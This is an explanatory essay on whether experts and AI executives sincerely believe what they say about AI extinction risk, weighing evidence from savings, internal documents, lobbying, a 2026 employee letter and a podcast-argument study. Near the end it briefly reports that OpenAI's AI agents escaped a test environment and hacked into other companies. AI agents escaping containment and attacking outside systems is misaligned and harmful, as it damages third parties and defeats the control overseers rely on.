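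The second Malawi study comes closest to testing the ignorance explanation, because people changed their behaviour after learning something. A similar experiment on AI could give some people expert estimates of the risk and then track their saving. However, all three studies were about people's own deaths. A few papers offer the nearest comparison to AI. They found that during the Cold War, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. Gloomy people might have saved less anyway, and Chow and colleagues thought that the research on such disasters had severe limitations.

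Even sincere worry about AI should often have little effect on saving. Suppose Tom has $100,000 to divide between now and old age. He values the two equally, earns no interest, and benefits less from each extra dollar, at the rate θ = 1 implies. If he is sure to reach old age, he saves $50,000. If there is a 5% chance of extinction before then, he saves about $48,700, and at 50% he still saves about $33,300. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 5% and pays into a pension as usual is therefore behaving rationally.

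People who expect AI to transform the economy might save more. In a model by Maresca (2025), households build up wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealth will give them a strategic advantage afterwards. So someone who saves heavily may be ignoring AI or preparing for it.

Career choices are just as ambiguous. Some of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed said the interview had changed their work, which suggests that ignorance or lack of thought had held them back. But a researcher who fears AI might move into safety research, join a leading company to influence it from inside, or stay put because they doubt they could help. A colleague without that fear might take the same job at that company for the salary.

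## Accusations of dishonesty and the documents behind them

A forecaster's career or pension can be consistent with several different beliefs about AI, so an accusation of dishonesty needs better evidence. The best evidence would be a private document giving a different estimate from the one the forecaster gave publicly at about the same time. If the estimates were made far apart, the forecaster may have changed their mind.

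Internal documents support accusations of dishonesty in other industries. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

### Researchers who said their field would fail

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell accuses other AI researchers of "denial". He cites a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society. The report claimed that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspects the real reason was tribalism, an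 instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack.

Proving dishonesty would require drafts or emails in which the report's writers admitted that superhuman AI was possible. Russell's only evidence is that the claim is weak. The sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", so its writers may have been dismissing film plots about robots rather than the possibility of superhuman software.

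AI researchers' forecasts in the confidential survey from 2016, the same year as the report, suggest that the field as a whole didn't think its goal was impossible. But different people wrote the report, so the difference between the forecasts and the report doesn't show that anyone hid a belief.

There is better evidence that concern for reputation kept researchers quiet. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided work on advanced future AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". The fear had a basis in experience. Early AI researchers had made grand predictions that failed, and the British government's science funders slashed their support for AI after a critical report in 1973.

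However, Baum also explains that many researchers considered long-term AI too speculative and untestable to count as good science. Someone who avoided the subject for that reason may have had no private forecast to hide.

Russell also lists arguments that he thinks hardly deserve an answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. These arguments look more like ignorance, which Yampolskiy also blamed, than lying, because someone who saw the danger and wanted to hide it would probably choose a better argument.

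A political motive is also hard to find. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes a passage from *Human Compatible* in which sceptics and believers both recommend that a few bright people start work on the problem and that nobody panic or ban AI research. Sceptics who agreed had no policy to defend by lying, though they may still have had reputations to protect.

### Scepticism as a political tool

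Seth Baum, who leads the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), looked for a more deliberate kind of dishonesty. In 2018 he asked whether people might spread doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to avoid regulation or protect research funding. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had done something similar. According to GCRI's *October Newsletter*, he found only "small hints" of it, but thought there could be much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

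Most of the debate at the time looked honest to Baum. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked the scholars they disagreed with. An earlier survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risk. The hints of dishonesty came from academics who played down hype to protect their field and from technology executives who had reason to fear regulation. Baum didn't have private documents from either group.

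The comparison with tobacco has limits. Outside scientists could count cancer cases, but nobody can yet measure the danger from superintelligence, and many of the people who understand AI best are paid to build it. This makes doubt easier to spread and easier to hold sincerely. ExxonMobil's scientists had data that contradicted the company's publicity, whereas an AI company's internal memo could show what its staff believed about extinction but not whether they were right.

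Regulation already affects AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. If the industry were following the tobacco companies' example, its leaders would be expected to play down the danger now. Several have instead called for ways to slow AI development.

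### Accusations of denial

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman accuses the political left of treating AI as the right once treated climate change. He says that sceptics raised a new objection each time the evidence contradicted the last one: first that chatbots were mere autocomplete, then that they would never reason, then that no serious business was using them, and then that the whole industry was a bubble.

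Much of what Bregman describes is ignorance, and he doesn't claim that these people privately believe something else. He writes that many sceptics seem to have tried ChatGPT in 2023, watched it struggle with a limerick and never gone back. He also discusses a popular statistic that 95% of companies' AI trials bring no measurable return. That 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a trial. Of the 20% that did, about a quarter succeeded. People who repeated the statistic without checking it were misinformed, but they weren't lying.

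The changing objections are also weak evidence of motivated belief. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that chatbots can't think, and other people argued that they don't make money, so the objections could have changed without anyone changing their argument. Even someone who did drop a claim because the evidence refuted it would be behaving honestly. Bregman's case would be stronger if he had found people who accepted flimsy evidence of AI's failures while demanding much better evidence of its successes.

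In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the opposite accusation. He thinks some people had worried about rogue AI for so long that they seized on recent progress as proof they were right, and saw themselves as potential saviours of humanity. He writes that they now "dance around inconvenient information" and get angry when people question them. This could explain why they became more certain, but not why they began to worry, because by his account they had already been worrying for years.

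Bregman expects readers to be suspicious of AI executives too, since scary stories sell AI models. He replies that academics with no stake in the companies have also moved their forecasts earlier. This is a reasonable check, and the surveys of AI researchers support him on timing. But between 2022 and 2023, as their forecasts moved earlier, the researchers became less pessimistic on average.

### Short timelines and extinction as salesmanship

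Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people who predict AGI soon attract more money and attention than people who don't, and that this distorts what everyone else hears. She began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. The organisation therefore wouldn't release the documents that could test her accusation. A trusted outsider could settle part of the question by reading them and reporting whether they contained serious reasons.

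Scott Alexander objected in a comment that Taylor was using "scam" to describe people who honestly report biased reasoning, which would make their forecasts motivated rather than insincere. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about when AGI would arrive, but said most of the people he knew who expected it soon worked at nonprofits. He had also heard such people complain that they were the ones who couldn't speak freely, for fear of seeming alarmist.

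Critics more often accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* collects some of the statements behind this accusation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction along with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

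Companies rarely sell a product by warning customers that it might kill them, but such warnings could attract investors, who may conclude that anything so dangerous must be valuable. A company might also express concern to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. An internal plan to use extinction as a selling point would prove the accusation of dishonesty, as would private risk estimates far below the public ones. Altman made all the statements in *Capital Brief* publicly, so they can't show what he said in private.

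### Private emails and lobbying

Court exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include a private email Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost definitely wasn't. If someone was going to build it anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

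The email fits what Altman said in public that year, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to advertise a chatbot. It isn't conclusive, because Musk was already worried about AI and Altman, who wanted his support, may have written it to please him.

Lobbying records can also reveal inconsistencies between what a company says publicly and what it asks of officials. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's planned AI law while its CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. In a paper it sent to the officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system by itself.

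This shows that OpenAI resisted a rule that could have cost it money, whatever it said about regulation in general. It doesn't show that Altman's warnings were insincere, because he was talking about much more capable systems than GPT-3. Better evidence of overstating would be a lobbying document in which OpenAI assured officials that those future systems posed little danger while its leaders were telling the public the opposite.

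### A letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

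Employees who say publicly that their company's work may get out of control could damage their careers, so the signatures are some evidence of sincere concern. But the risk was probably small for most of them. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for pacing AI. Each signer also had hundreds of colleagues to share the blame.

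Some signatories may have taken a larger risk. Metz and Ghaffary mention in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees were already circulating the petition before its publication, so early signatories may not have known how their employers would react. Others added comments that went well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive.

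The signatures are weaker evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or calling for an immediate slowdown. He still concludes that many employees are "terrified". Some of them may be, but someone who puts the risk at 2% could also want the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

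The letter may also reduce pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An anonymous survey shows only how many people are worried, but the letter lets a worried researcher point to named colleagues at rival companies.

Most of the signatories presumably went on building AI, but that doesn't make them insincere. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer an agreement to slow down. An employee of either company could therefore support an agreement and keep working until one was reached. The employee might also support it out of self-interest, because it would restrain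 competitors.

### Why a changed statement may be honest

Altman's public position on regulation has changed more than once. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released such models would be "disastrous". In July 2026 he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

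The last change came just after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

An honest person can change position abruptly after an event like this. Suppose an executive sees a 10% chance that AI will soon become uncontrollable and would support a slowdown only if the chance were above 25%, so he sincerely opposes one. Then his company's models escape from a test, which he considers five times as likely if AI will soon become uncontrollable as if it won't. His odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%, and he now sincerely supports a slowdown.

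Altman would look the same to outsiders if he had believed 36% all along and spoke up only once it was safe. He made his remark on the day the employees published their letter, so his audience and the evidence changed at the same time, and the timing can't show which explanation is right. Pausing training is better evidence of real concern than the remark because it delayed OpenAI's work, though a company might also pause to limit its legal liability or repair its reputation. Altman's private messages from before the incident would be more informative.

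Senators were also more interested in regulating AI in 2023 than in 2025, so his earlier change could reflect what his audience wanted to hear. But he may have decided that licensing would be slow or would give China an advantage. People can also change their minds about a policy without changing their estimate of the danger.

### What the two sides argue about

Researchers can study the reasons people give even without private documents. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme, to study what guests said about AI's risks and effects. They used several AI models to break each argument into premises and sort these into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values.

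The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, including those of people who had never met. They looked for underlying conflicts, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. Koçak and colleagues compared the results with what they would expect if each type of premise caused disagreement in proportion to how often people used it.

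| Type of premise | Share of underlying disagreements about extinction | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable and broadly agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually, leaving time to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thought permanent control was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

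Disagreements about jobs also came mainly from forecasts and claims about cause and effect. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of those arguments to be sure.

These results suggest that ignorance of current facts explains little of the disagreement among the podcast's guests. They fit the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that sceptics and worried experts still disagreed after weeks of discussion. But the guests were mostly experts or people close to the field, so the results don't show how much ignorance matters among the public. The method also involves some guesswork, because 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had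 no reservations about 196.

The study can't detect dishonesty. Koçak and colleagues assumed that speakers were trying to be coherent, not that they were honest, and they made no claims about anyone's motives. An insincere sceptic would probably argue about causes and forecasts too, since those are hard to check. Tobacco companies did the same when they disputed whether smoking caused cancer.
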